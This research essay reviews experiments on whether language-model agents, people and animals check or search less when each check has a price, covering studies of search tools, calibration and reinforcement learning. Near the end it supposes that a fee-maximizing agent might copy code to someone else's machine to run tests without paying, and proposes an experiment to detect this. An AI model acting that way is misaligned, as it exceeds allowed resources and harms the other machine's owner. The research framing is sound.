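The small models made about twice as many calls under the higher limit and were right no more often. If useless results had made them stop, they would have stopped at about the same point under either limit. With the enforced rule, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B did so, answering at the sixth action whether they had eight or sixteen. Qwen3-32B depended less on the deadline, but its contrast was 0.00 when it knew the limit, so its earlier answers seem to have depended on elapsed time rather than the evidence.

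### What a price of 0.05 changed

The price condition kept the stated limit and added a fee of 0.05 points per search or lookup. A correct answer earned 1 point, a wrong or missing answer earned nothing, and the agent was prompted to maximize its total. Zhang and colleagues report success rates and scores net of fees, both averaged over all six versions of the task. The average number of calls can be calculated from the difference between the two.

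| Model | Calls with no price | Calls at 0.05 points | Contrast with no price | Contrast at 0.05 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.9 | 5.0 | −0.18 | −0.18 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.4 | 5.3 | −0.10 | −0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.9 | 3.9 | −0.20 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6 | 3.5 | 0.00 | +0.09 |

The price hardly changed how many times the models called the tool. That alone doesn't show that they ignored the price, because searching was well worth 0.05 points when the tool worked, and the averages would hide a modest drop in calls when it was broken. The timing of the answers is more informative, because even when the tool always failed, the small models still typically answered at the eighth action.

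A rough calculation suggests that agents should have stopped sooner when searches had a price, unless they were fairly confident that the tool would recover. After five useless results, an agent with eight actions can search twice more, at a total cost of 0.10 points, and still answer at the end. Qwen3-8B was right about 15% of the time when it had to answer after five failures, and 41% of the time in a separate test where the tool then recovered. Recovery would be worth about 0.26 points, so two more searches are worthwhile only if the chance of recovery is above roughly 38%. When searches are free, any chance of recovery justifies continuing.

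Qwen3-32B's contrast of +0.09 suggests that, once calls had a price, it decided when to stop partly based on its judgments. But the contrast shrank to +0.04, which is indistinguishable from zero, when Zhang and colleagues compared only decisions made under the same pattern of tool failures.

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed the most. On its own, it almost never answered when the tool always failed. With the price stated, it answered 98.5% of those questions, typically at the seventh action. It was no more likely to answer after a longer failure than after a shorter one at the same step. Its average success rose from 52% to 66%, higher than the 61% it reached with the enforced rule on the same questions. It made only about 0.2 fewer calls per question, so it gained by answering more often rather than by searching less. Unlike the original prompt, the price prompt also told Haiku about its limit and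 allowed it to answer from memory. Without a run with those two changes but no price, it is unclear how much of the change was due to the price.

### Would an outcome-maximizer have kept searching?

An outcome-maximizer should show a flat response to price, but it should also avoid anything that makes a right answer less likely. In the original runs, where searches were free, Zhang and colleagues identified the first point at which an agent had judged five results in a row useless. They compared how often the agent was right if it had to answer at that point with how often it was right after its actual choice, which was nearly always to continue.

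| Model | Right if it answered then | Right after what it actually did |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.1% | 6.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 1.3% |

Continuing to search took about two and a half more calls and made success much less likely. An agent that wants a right answer regardless of price has no reason to continue, and neither does one that weighs the price of checking against its benefit. The behavior looks more like a search routine, or like the policy of checking until the deadline in the earlier table.

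These figures are weaker evidence against outcome-maximizing than they look, because the extra searches did no harm in themselves. The agents were wrong mainly because they ran out of actions before answering, and nobody had told them their actions were limited. An agent that expects to have plenty of time may reasonably try again and answer later. Not knowing the limit seems to explain much of the behaviour of two of the models. When the tool always failed, Llama-3.1-8B answered 4 of 300 questions without knowing the limit and 215 when it knew, and Qwen3-8B went from 8 to 235. Qwen2.5-7B only went from 156 to 175.

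An outcome-maximizer that knew its deadline and thought the tool might recover would search until its last action and then guess, so late answers alone don't count against outcome-maximizing. Stronger evidence against it is that the three small models left 125, 85 and 65 of the 300 questions unanswered even when told the limit, though a guess could only have helped. Some of these may have been failures to write an action in the required format, which would show a lack of skill rather than anything about the agent's aims.

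### Did they believe that searching would pay?

Perhaps the agents knew that the results so far were useless but expected better ones. Qwen3-8B did overestimate its chance of success if it kept searching. This explanation fits Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B less well, because they usually kept searching even when their own estimates gave answering immediately a better chance of success. Llama-3.1-8B answered at only 32 of 595 such points and Qwen2.5-7B at 267 of 2,443. This is better evidence against outcome-maximizing than the success rates, since it doesn't assume that the models' beliefs were correct. It does assume that the models act on the estimates they give when asked.

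Forecasting the benefit of a search is hard even when the tool works. In *SearchHorizonBench*, Ning, Li and Kong (2026) ran language-model agents repeatedly on the same questions, with and without further searching. The gain from further searching varied widely between questions (standard deviation 21.4 percentage points), but no forecasting method they fitted to earlier runs explained even 2% of this variation. A language model's unadjusted forecasts were less accurate than assuming the average gain for every question. Poor forecasts could easily explain why an agent searches when it doesn't need to, but they are a less convincing explanation for a sixth search with a tool that has just returned five paragraphs about unrelated subjects.

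Another possibility is that agents are biased in favour of their own searches. In *From Inertia to Objectivity*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed models irrelevant search results and asked for the next step. The right choice was to search again with new words. Models opened one of the irrelevant pages more often when the results appeared to come from their own query than when the same results appeared as outside information. The paper attributes this to distorted judgment, but it infers the judgment from the model's choice of action. Its experiment therefore can't distinguish a model that misjudges the results from one that judges them correctly and opens a page anyway. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* measured judgment and action separately, and found that the judgments were accurate even though the model had made the searches itself.

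A similar gap appears in the decision to use a tool. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) established which problems each of four small open models could reliably solve alone, then offered the models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. Qwen3-8B called the calculator on 1,526 of 4,000 arithmetic problems that it could reliably solve without one. Across the four models, between 26.5% and 54.0% of decisions about the calculator didn't match the model's needs. A simple classifier could often predict from a model's internal activations whether the model needed help, and most of the mismatches arose where the model's action departed from this signal. But a classifier can pick up information that the model never uses, so the signal may not show that the model knew whether it needed help.

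### Larger models and a partial exception

The clearest results come from models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. More capable models may behave differently, but they don't necessarily search less. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) found in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* that unnecessary searching was more pronounced in complex reasoning models and in systems built for long research tasks, and that irrelevant search results made it worse. Zhang and colleagues found that Qwen3-32B had a different problem with its reasoning mode on, which was giving up on tools too early. When a tool always failed, the model answered 97% of questions from memory, compared with 11% without reasoning. But when a tool recovered after two failures, it still answered 47% of questions before seeing a real result.

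Without prompting, only Claude Sonnet 5 partly relied on the evidence to decide when to stop searching. When the tool always failed, it answered 69 of 100 questions. In a separate run, the enforced rule took effect on 65 of those questions. Without the rule, Sonnet ran out of actions on 29 of those 65, while Haiku had run out on 282 of 284.

Some of Sonnet's step-by-step judgments were missing, so Zhang and colleagues compared a tool that failed from the start with one that failed from the third result, again at the same step. Sonnet was 12 percentage points more likely to answer after the longer failure, while Haiku was 2 points less likely. With the enforced rule, the difference was 16 to 19 points for Llama-3.1-8B and the two Qwen3 models, so Sonnet responded substantially to the evidence. Sonnet could still improve, since the enforced rule raised its success with the failing tool from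 40% to 51%.

Nobody told Sonnet that searches had a price, so its results don't show whether it would also search less if the price were higher. For the models that did see a price, the experiment tested only 0.05 points. A model that ignored this price might still search less at 0.20 or 0.50 points, which would outweigh the benefit of many searches even with a working tool.

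## Is insensitivity to price due to missing estimates or to training?

An agent may keep checking at a higher price because it doesn't know what a check is worth. To weigh a fee of 5 points against the benefit of a test, it needs to estimate how likely its work is to be wrong. Or it may have that estimate but not use it, like the models that judged five search results useless and then searched again. Or training may have given it a routine that suits an environment where checks are free. Any of these causes can produce a flat demand curve, but supplying the missing estimate should help only in the first case.

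*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) supplied such estimates to Qwen3-8B in three tasks. It set the price of information with a discount factor, which multiplies the final reward each time the agent gathers information, so a lower factor means a higher price.

### Finding a prize in one of three boxes

In the simplest task, one of three boxes contains a prize worth 1 point. At each step the agent can look inside a box, which shrinks the prize by the discount factor, or end the game by guessing.

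Suppose box A has a 4% chance of holding the prize, B has 68% and C has 28%, and the discount factor is 0.2. Guessing B at once earns 0.68 points on average. Looking inside B first, and guessing C if B is empty, earns 0.192. When the prompt gave these odds and Qwen3-8B could write out its reasoning, it made this comparison and guessed B. With the same odds but without written reasoning, it looked inside A, then inside B, and then guessed C, when the prize was worth 0.04 points.

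The table gives the results for 100 games.

| What the model had | Games matching the optimal policy | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Neither odds nor reasoning | 11% | 0.441 |
| Odds only | 20% | 0.436 |
| Reasoning only | 23% | 0.476 |
| Odds and reasoning | 94% | 0.625 |
| (Optimal policy) | 100% | 0.649 |

The model with odds but no reasoning had an estimate and didn't use it. The 23% understates how well the model with reasoning but no odds did, because the optimal policy knows the odds, and an agent that doesn't know them can match it only by luck, however well it weighs the price. Without odds, the best an agent can do is treat the boxes as equally likely, guess at once when the discount factor is below 0.5, and look first when it is higher. If the eleven factors in the experiment (0, 0.1 and so on up to 1) are equally common, this earns about 0.50 points per game. Qwen3-8B earned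 nearly as much, 0.476. In one game, it assumed equal odds and correctly calculated that guessing was worth 0.33 points and looking 0.13. So in this task the reasoning model was already weighing the price but lacked the odds.

### An error in the stated rule

The main text of *Calibrate-Then-Act* gives a slightly wrong rule for the optimal policy. Under this rule, the agent guesses only if the best box's probability is greater than the discount factor. Suppose the probabilities are 50%, 25% and 25% and the factor is 0.6. The agent would look, because 0.5 is less than 0.6. If it looks inside the best box, it finds the prize half the time and earns 0.6 points. Otherwise two equally likely boxes remain, and the best it can do is look again and earn 0.36. Looking therefore earns 0.48 on average, while guessing immediately earns 0.50, so the agent should guess.

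The rule is exact when only two boxes are left, because one look always reveals where the prize is. With three boxes left, the agent may still be uncertain after a look, so looking is worth less than the rule implies.

This error doesn't affect the 94%, because Ding and colleagues scored the model against an algorithm in their appendix, which calculates the value of each option correctly and guesses in this example. If anything, 94% may be too low, because the algorithm returns only one action at each step, even when another is equally good. With probabilities of 45%, 40% and 15% and a factor of 0.6, the agent earns 0.51 points whether it looks inside the most likely box and guesses the second most likely if that is empty, or looks inside the second most likely and guesses the most likely. The average reward avoids this problem, and the model with odds and reasoning earned 96% of the optimal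 policy's average reward.

### Looking up an answer

Real tasks rarely state the odds of being right. In the second task, Qwen3-8B answered 1,000 questions about obscure facts, either from memory or after retrieving a passage. Retrieving multiplied the reward by a discount factor between 0.1 and 0.65. The model was right 22.6% of the time when it never retrieved and 57.8% when it always did. It should retrieve if 57.8% times the discount factor is more than its chance of being right from memory. For an average question, the two options break even at a discount factor of 0.226 / 0.578, or about 0.39. Retrieval is worthwhile at any discount factor above 0.09 if the model has a 5% chance of being right from memory, but at none of the factors used in the task if it has a 50% chance.

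| Policy | Questions with retrieval | Right | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrieve | 0% | 22.6% | 0.226 |
| Always retrieve | 100% | 57.8% | 0.213 |
| Model without reasoning | 97.7% | 61.9% | 0.244 |
| Model with reasoning | 61.4% | 50.1% | 0.283 |
| Model with reasoning and estimates | 65.3% | 51.2% | 0.293 |

Without reasoning, the model retrieved almost every time at every discount factor. With reasoning, it responded only weakly to the discount factor, and tended to answer when it could produce a plausible answer and retrieve otherwise. An agent that followed the 0.39 rule perfectly but couldn't tell easy questions from hard ones would earn about 0.26, less than the model earned, so knowing which questions to look up mattered more here than responding to the discount factor.

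Ding and colleagues got an estimate for each question by asking the model how confident it was and then correcting the figure using the model's past results. The correction was needed because the model's stated confidence was off by about 62 percentage points on average, compared with about 3 after correction. Since the model was usually wrong when it answered from memory, an error that large must have been mostly overconfidence, and a model that acted on its uncorrected figures would rarely have looked anything up.

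With the corrected estimates, the model retrieved more often when the price of retrieval was low and less often when it was high. Its overall retrieval rate rose only slightly, so a total count would not have shown the improvement. Reward rose by only 0.01, which could be due to chance.

### Testing a file before reading it

The third task is the closest to checking code. The agent has to answer a question from a data file, such as the average salary, without knowing three details of the file's format: which character separates the columns, which kind of quotation mark it uses, and whether to skip the first row. The file's name contains clues. For example, "_eu" suggests that semicolons separate the columns. The agent can run a test that reveals any one of the details, or run its code and see whether it works. Each test reduces the reward by one factor and each run of the code by another.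 Ding and colleagues set the price of a run at half, one, two or four times the price of a test.

Qwen3-8B always tested something before running any code, at all four relative prices. Ding and colleagues then trained it on 1,400 such tasks, at all four prices, using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Its accuracy rose to 99.7%, but it still always tested first.

This looks like a routine, but an agent that weighs costs and knows nothing about the file might do the same. Suppose that each test multiplies the reward by 0.75. The agent can test all three details and then run its code, or it can run the code on its best guess and do the tests only if that fails. The clues point to the right value of each detail about 67% of the time, so a guess at all three is right about 30% of the time. Without clues there are twelve equally likely combinations, and a guess is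 right 8% of the time. If a failed run reveals nothing else, the average rewards are:

| Price of running the code | Test first | Guess first, with clues | Guess first, without clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half a test | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.36 |
| Four tests | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

An agent that can use the clues should guess first when running code is cheap and test first when it is expensive. One that can't should test first at both prices, so it would look insensitive to price even if it weighed costs perfectly.

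However, a missing estimate probably doesn't fully explain the insensitivity to price. In one case, the trained agent had a ".tsv" file, a format that usually separates columns with tabs. It worked out that tabs were likely but decided to run the test anyway to be safe, and never mentioned what tests or code would cost.

Ding and colleagues also trained a small separate model on the same tasks to turn file names into probabilities, and put its predictions in the agent's prompt. Even without training, the agent now sometimes ran code first, and did so less often as the price of running code increased. Its average reward rose from 0.229 to 0.240. After reinforcement learning with the estimates, it reached 0.268, compared with 0.259 for the agent trained without them.

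The gain after training appeared only when a run cost half as much as a test or the same amount. At higher prices, testing first was already a good policy, and the two trained agents did equally well. A fixed rule of running code first with the small model's best guess of the format did about as well as the adaptive agent, except when a run cost four times as much as a test. So most of the benefit came from knowing the likely format, and only a little from adjusting to the price. When Ding and colleagues replaced the predictions with equal odds, the reward fell to 0.251, below that of the agent trained without any estimates, so merely having probabilities in the prompt doesn't explain the improvement.

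### Training with free searches and with priced ones

Many agents learn to use tools without any penalty for using them. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) notes that developers train most leading search agents with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This reward gives a model no reason to skip a useless search. According to the training prompt in *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026), the model can search any number of times, although the software stops it after four turns.

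Gul, Cardie and Goyal (2025), in *Pay-Per-Search Models Are Abstention Models*, trained the small model Qwen2.5-3B with and without a price on searches. When searches were free, the model averaged 1.0 search per question on a set of questions that needed one fact, and 3.00 on each of two sets whose questions needed several. Averages this close to whole numbers suggest that it made the same number of searches for every question within a set.

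To add a price, Gul and colleagues had the model attempt each training question several times. If any attempt found the right answer without searching, correct attempts that had searched earned less. From their formulas, one unnecessary search cost about 10% of the reward under the mildest penalty, 50% under a harsher one, and all of it under the strictest. On the single-fact questions, the three trained models behaved as follows:

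| Cost of one unnecessary search | Questions on which the model searched | Right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the reward | 99.8% | 59.8% |
| 50% | 64.8% | 54.4% |
| 100% | 63.6% | 56.4% |

Under the mildest penalty, the model kept up its routine searches. Under the strictest, it learned to skip searches it didn't need. It was right on 57% of the questions it answered from memory, whereas a model trained without a search tool was right on only 26% of all questions. Nobody gave it estimates of its own knowledge, so it must have learned to tell fairly well which questions it could answer without searching. On the two sets of questions that needed several facts, the same penalty cut the average number of searches from 3 to 1.1 on one set and to 1.6 on the other. Accuracy fell by 3 percentage points on the first set and rose by 1 on the second, so most of the routine searches had helped little.

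A flat demand curve doesn't prove that checks were free during training, because training with a price can also create a routine. Gul and colleagues normally began training by showing the model examples with various numbers of searches. When they left out this step, the strictest penalty made the model stop searching altogether on both sets of multi-fact questions, and only 10% of its answers on one set were right. In another experiment, they replaced the search engine with a helper that always gave the right answer. Every model learned to ask for help on every question within 50 steps of training, even under the strictest penalty. The models would have earned more by answering the questions they knew, but asking was such an easy way to earn a reward that they never discovered this.

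None of these models' prompts included a price, so the table doesn't show how any of the models would respond to a new price.

### Training with the price in the prompt

*Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-Play* (Berant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) stated the price of a clarifying question and varied it. The assistant received questions that were often ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has, which could refer to the men's or women's team. It could answer, list several answers, or ask what the user meant. It earned up to 100 points for accuracy and lost 0, 2 or 20 points for a clarifying question. It also lost points for the words in its answer.

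| Model | Asked at 0 points | Asked at 2 points | Asked at 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 24% | 34% | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34% | 30% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after training | 55% | 43% | 18% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash asked about twice as often when a question cost 20 points as when it was free. Missing estimates can't explain this, because an agent that uses the price correctly won't check more as the price rises, however bad its estimates are, as long as the price doesn't change them. The model was evidently misusing the price. Before training, Gemma 2 9B also asked more often at higher prices. Prompting it to reason about the reward for each action made it ask about equally often at every price, but not less often as the price rose.

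To train Gemma, Berant and colleagues generated 192 conversations for each question at various prices. They found which sequence of actions earned the most on average at each price, and trained the model on the best examples of that sequence. The trained model also adjusted sensibly to prices it hadn't seen in training. So a developer can teach one model to follow a stated price, as long as the price varies during training. Gemini 3 Flash responded in the right direction without this training, so newer models may need it less.

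The trained model's demand curve looks better than its individual decisions. When raising the price from 0 to 20 should have changed whether it asked, it made the right change only 45% of the time, or 62% on a second set of questions, about financial documents.

Getting information can also use up an agent's turns rather than its points. Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, built 3,300 simulated tasks, such as managing a shop's stock, in which inspecting hidden information took turns that the agent also needed for making decisions. Models did well when they saw the mathematical problem written out in full, but much worse when they had to act in the simulation. Training in these simulations raised the average score of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B from 0.204 to 0.815, on a scale where 0 is a simple default policy and 1 is the best possible result with full information.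 Shen and colleagues conclude that the model mostly had to learn how to act step by step, rather than how to solve the problem. But the score depends on all of the model's decisions, so it doesn't show whether the model learned to inspect less.

### Leaving the comparison to software

In the agent that Dong and colleagues built to ask clarifying questions, software, rather than the language model, compares the value of a question with its price. The model lists what the user might want and assigns a probability to each possibility. It then proposes questions, predicts the likely answers, and revises its probabilities for each answer. The software uses these probabilities to calculate each question's value of information, and it asks the best question only if that value exceeds the price.

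Dong and colleagues compared the agent that used an explicit calculation with agents that asked questions until their confidence passed a threshold. Those agents used confidence-target checking, so their threshold needed tuning for each task and price. The agent with the explicit calculation needed no tuning, and it matched or beat the best-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions.

One of the two models behind this agent was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which asked more questions at higher prices in the experiment by Berant and colleagues. The tasks differed, but this suggests that the model can produce usable estimates and has trouble comparing them with a price.

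### Telling the causes apart

An experimenter can separate the three causes by giving the agent more help at each stage. Suppose a test is worth 12 points and an agent runs it whether it costs 3 points or 28. The experimenter first tells the agent how likely its work is to be wrong and how often the test catches an error. If the agent now skips the test at 28 points but still runs it at 3, it was missing an estimate.

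If the agent still runs the test at both prices, the experimenter can tell it that the test is worth 12 points. An agent that then stops testing had the numbers it needed but hadn't worked out the test's value from them. One that keeps testing is more likely following a routine, provided that it understands the scoring and cares about the score. The prompt should state the value without telling the agent what to do, or the experiment will measure obedience. The experiment should also include a control with uninformative numbers, such as the equal odds Ding and colleagues used, because any mention of probabilities may lead the agent to think about costs.

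This procedure can identify a routine but not what caused it. To show that free checks in training were the cause, researchers would have to train two copies of one model, one with free checks and one with priced checks, and then test both across the same range of stated prices. Gul and colleagues trained models both ways but never stated a price. Berant and colleagues stated prices but didn't train a copy with free questions for comparison.

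## Do people and animals buy less information when it costs more?

When psychologists charge people for each piece of information, people usually buy less as the price rises, so a flat demand curve in an AI agent would be more surprising than if people had one too. However, people often adjust too little, buying too little information when it is cheap and too much when it is expensive.

### Experiments that charge for each observation

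In *Information sampling behavior with explicit sampling costs*, Juni, Gureckis and Maloney (2016) asked people to touch a hidden circle on a screen. People could buy cues, which were dots scattered around the circle's centre, but each cue reduced the prize for hitting the circle. According to *Efficient visual information sampling develops late in childhood* (Jones, Landin and colleagues, 2019), people bought fewer cues when each one cost more. They bought about 1.5 cues too many in the high-stakes condition and made no consistent error in the other. But both the prize and the price differed between the two conditions, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of price.

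*Psychological Models of Deferred Decision Making* (Busemeyer and Rapoport, 1988) varied the price of a test while keeping the stakes fixed. Volunteers played doctors deciding which of two equally likely diseases a patient had. Each test pointed to the right disease 65% of the time, and people could buy as many tests as they liked. A wrong diagnosis cost 25 cents in the first experiment and 20 cents in the second. The table compares the average number of tests people bought with the average under the best stopping rule. The second average follows from the stopping points that Busemeyer and Rapoport calculated.

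| Experiment | Price of a test | Best average | Average bought |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Starts at 4 cents and halves each time | At least 18 | 9.6 |
| First | 0.25 cents | 11.3 | 8.9 |
| First | Rises steeply with each test | 2.5 | 4.6 |
| Second | 0.4 cents | 7.3 | 6.2 |
| Second | Starts at 0.1 cents and rises by 40% each time | 4.4 | 5.8 |
| Second | Starts at 0.1 cents and rises by 80% each time | 3.1 | 4.7 |

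People bought too few tests when the best number was high and too many when it was low. But the first experiment had only six people and the second had four, so individual differences matter. The one person who took part in both bought 11.0 tests at 0.25 cents and 5.2 at 0.4 cents, a larger drop than the best rule required.

Lu, Yi and Zhang (2019), in *Autistic traits influence the strategic diversity of information sampling*, tested 104 adults. Each person saw two jars of pink and blue beads with opposite proportions, and drew beads from one of them to work out which it was. A right answer earned 10 points minus the cost of the beads, and a wrong answer earned nothing. From the formula for expected earnings, the best numbers of beads are:

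| Price per bead | Jars split 60/40 | Jars split 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | As many as possible (limit 20) | As many as possible (limit 20) |
| 0.1 points | 13 | 7 |
| 0.4 points | 1 | 3 |

People drew fewer beads as the price rose, but they drew too few when beads were free or cost 0.1 points, and too many when beads cost 0.4 points. Carelessness could explain part of this, because careless mistakes can only lower the number drawn when the best number is the maximum, and mostly raise it when the best number is one. But at 0.1 points people could have erred in either direction, and they still drew too few.

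Lu and colleagues found that people's choices were worth, on average, 94% of the maximum expected earnings. Someone who always drew five beads, whatever the price or the jars, would also have averaged 94%, so this figure doesn't show that people responded well to price. Because moderate mistakes reduce earnings only slightly in this game, the number of beads people drew is much better evidence of how they respond to price.

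The same pattern appeared among the healthy volunteers in *Hyperreactivity to uncertainty is a key feature of subjective cognitive impairment*, who bought too few samples at a low price and too many at a high one. People in that study also responded less to the price when they started with more credit.

### Why people respond too little

Busemeyer and Rapoport compared seven explanations of when people stop buying tests. The most promising was a short-sighted rule under which people buy another test if the expected loss from deciding now is greater than the test's price. The rule would be right if the next test were certain to reveal the truth, but it overvalues an unreliable test.

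Suppose tests cost 0.25 cents each and positive results lead negative ones by four. The chance of a wrong diagnosis is about 7.8%, so with 25 cents at stake the expected loss is 1.9 cents, nearly eight times the price of another test. But the next result can only change the lead to three or five, so it can't change the diagnosis. Someone following the short-sighted rule would buy the test anyway, when the best rule is to stop.

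To explain why people bought too few tests when tests were cheap, Busemeyer and Rapoport added a cost of waiting to their model, which grew with each test. In the rounds where every test cost 0.25 cents, they estimated that waiting for the tenth test cost the equivalent of 1.2 to 10.2 cents, depending on the person. These figures are rough, because the model didn't fully reproduce when people stopped buying tests.

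A hidden cost like this also weakens the response to a stated price. If waiting adds 1 cent to every test, doubling the stated price from 0.25 to 0.5 cents raises the full price by only 20%, from 1.25 to 1.5 cents. A person who weighs costs perfectly could therefore seem fairly insensitive to the stated price.

People can also check far too much when checking uses up time or opportunities. *Information acquisition in Adapt/Exchange decisions* (Müller and Pohl, 2024) describes experiments by Fiedler and colleagues (2021) in which people looked at the past performance of two stocks before choosing one. Each look left less time for other decisions, but people kept looking for so long that they greatly reduced their total payoff. In a 1966 experiment by Tversky and Edwards, people gave up a chance to win points each time they gathered information. Jones and colleagues report that participants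 gathered eight to nine times the optimal amount.

### Checking in obsessive-compulsive disorder

Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) may repeatedly check that a window is closed. *Increased decision thresholds enhance information gathering performance in juvenile Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder (OCD)* examined how young patients gather information when it is free and when it costs points. Its card task resembles the one in *Boosting Serotonin Increases Information Gathering by Reducing Subjective Cognitive Costs*, where players turn over some of 25 cards and guess which of two colours is more common among all 25. In the free version of that task, a right guess earns 100 points and a wrong one loses 100. In the priced version, a right guess earns 250 points minus 10 for each card opened, and a wrong one still loses 100.

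A right guess after seven cards earns 180 points in the priced version. A player who is 80% sure should open one more card only if it would raise their chance of guessing right to at least 83%.

The young patients gathered more information than the comparison group and performed better, which suggests that the comparison group stopped too early. In a model of their choices, the difference came from a higher decision threshold, so the patients required stronger evidence before guessing. People's subjective costs in the model also didn't match the points charged. *Increased decision thresholds trigger extended information gathering across the compulsivity spectrum* connects higher thresholds with compulsivity more generally and notes that most studies, though not all, link OCD with gathering more information.

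Someone with a high threshold, like someone with a strict confidence target, checks more at a given price but may still check less when the price rises. A weaker response to price is a different abnormality. *The role of the human hippocampus in decision-making under uncertainty* found it in patients with autoimmune limbic encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain that can damage the hippocampus. Patients and healthy volunteers both bought fewer samples when samples cost more, but the patients cut back less. They bought about as many as the volunteers when samples were cheap, and more when samples were expensive.

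So even among patients, a heavy checker and a person who responds weakly to price can be different people.

### How animal researchers identify habits

In animal research, a habit is an action that continues after its outcome has lost its value or no longer depends on the action. Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind for free. They then made some rats ill after eating the pellets they had worked for, and others ill after eating the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those that had learned to dislike the pellets they had worked for pressed it less than the others did.

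The lever delivered no food during this test, so the rats could not have pressed less because pressing now brought something unpleasant. The rats that pressed less must have remembered which pellets the lever produced and taken into account that they no longer wanted them. Adams (1982) found that longer training could remove this effect. Rats that had earned 100 pellets pressed less after the pellets lost their value, but rats that had earned 500 pressed about as much as before.

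In another test, called contingency degradation, the animal still wants the food but gets it just as often when it does nothing. An animal that keeps pressing at the old rate isn't responding to what its action achieves. The useless check proposed earlier for AI agents is similar because its result no longer depends on the quality of the work.

Results with people are less consistent. Tricomi, Balleine and O'Doherty (2009) had people press buttons for snacks, then let them eat one snack until they no longer wanted it. People who had practised for one day then pressed less for that snack, but people who had practised for three days didn't. However, de Wit and colleagues (2018) reported five experiments in which longer practice didn't produce habits. A few days of practice may be too little, or people may notice that the situation has changed and think about what they are doing.

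People and monkeys may also buy useless information because they enjoy knowing, rather than out of habit. Lu and colleagues note that both will give up some reward to learn a result early even when they can no longer change it, especially if the news is good. An AI agent that buys a useless check might likewise value the information for its own sake.

### Measuring demand

Most of the animal research on price concerns food and drugs rather than information. Experimenters raise the price of a food pellet by requiring more lever presses for it, then record how many pellets the animal earns. Hursh and Silberberg (2008) proposed a formula for the resulting demand curve:

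log₁₀ Q = log₁₀ Q₀ + k(e^(−αQ₀C) − 1)

Q is the amount consumed at price C, and Q₀ is the amount consumed when it is free. k sets the range of the curve in powers of ten, and α sets how quickly consumption falls as the price rises. C times Q₀ is the total price of the full amount the animal wants. Using this total makes α comparable between large and small pellets, because an animal that needs twice as many small pellets faces twice the total price at the same C.

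The formula could describe average checking by an AI agent. Suppose two agents each make 10 checks when checking is free, and k is 2 for both:

| Price per check | Checks if α = 0.005 | Checks if α = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8.0 | 9.6 |
| 2 points | 6.5 | 9.1 |
| 4 points | 4.3 | 8.3 |
| 8 points | 2.2 | 7.0 |
| 40 points | 0.2 | 2.2 |

The second agent's α is a fifth of the first's, so the price must be five times as high to reduce its checking by the same amount. The elasticity under this formula is −2.3kαQ₀C × e^(−αQ₀C). For the first agent, it goes from about −0.2 at a price of 1 point to −1.2 at 8 points.

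Hursh and Silberberg take a low α to mean that the animal values the good highly. But a habit can also produce a low α, so an experimenter needs to devalue the food to find out why demand barely falls.

A perfect weigher generally has a lower α when a right answer is worth more, so researchers can compare α between two AI agents only if the stakes are the same for both and the price of checking is in the same units. The formula also gives a smooth curve that never reaches zero, unlike the stepped curve of a weigher facing a single task.

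### Comparing people with AI agents

An agent that reduces its checking less than it should is behaving like many people. An agent that doesn't reduce it at all, over prices where the best number falls from 13 to 1, is doing something that people in these experiments generally didn't do. (The MIT basket game also tested people and models at the same prices, but it varied the price of only one row.)

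People and models differ most when checking is free. A person still spends time and effort opening another card, while a model told that "each check costs 0 points" doesn't get tired. If the model makes every useful check, it is closer to the best policy than most people are. Time and effort can't explain why people buy too much information at high prices, though, because they should make people buy less.

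*Developmental Differences in Information Sampling Effort* also varied how hard information was to get, by changing the number of mouse clicks needed for each observation. Adolescents gathered more information than adults when little effort was required, and still did as the effort increased. Requiring a model to issue more commands per check wouldn't be equivalent, because although the extra commands would use tokens and lengthen the transcript, there is no reason to assume that the model finds them tiring.

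People in these experiments also had much more practice than an agent usually gets. Busemeyer and Rapoport's volunteers each diagnosed 1,125 patients and learned after each one whether they had been right. Before every choice, the screen displayed the price of the next test, the cost of an error and the amount already spent. An agent that reads the price once at the start of a long task gets no such reminders or feedback. For a fair comparison, the experimenter should repeat the price before each check and give the agent the results of its earlier tasks, or compare it with people on their first attempt.

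## Does sensitivity to price show that an agent is not a maximizer?

No, because a maximizer that counts the cost of checking also checks less when the price rises. The value-of-information agent in the $50 example is a maximizer, and it went from three checks at 2 cents each to none at $10. A fall in checking shows that price affects an agent's behavior, which is true of many maximizers and many satisficers.

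Bostrom's paperclip counter is dangerous because it checks whatever the price. If an agent checks less as the price rises, that rules out this kind of maximizing, but only at the prices tested and for costs that the agent counts. An agent that maximizes its score minus fees has a reason to find ways to check without paying, as well as to check less. If the fee applies to tests on the project's own server, the agent could copy the code to someone else's machine and run the tests there, since the other owner's electricity bill doesn't affect its score. An experimenter can look for this by leaving such a route open and seeing whether the agent uses it more as the fee rises.

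### Satisficers that ignore the price

The agent with a confidence target of 2% is a satisficer, and it made one check at every price from zero to $10. Treating a flat curve as a sign of maximizing and a falling curve as a sign of satisficing would misclassify both agents.

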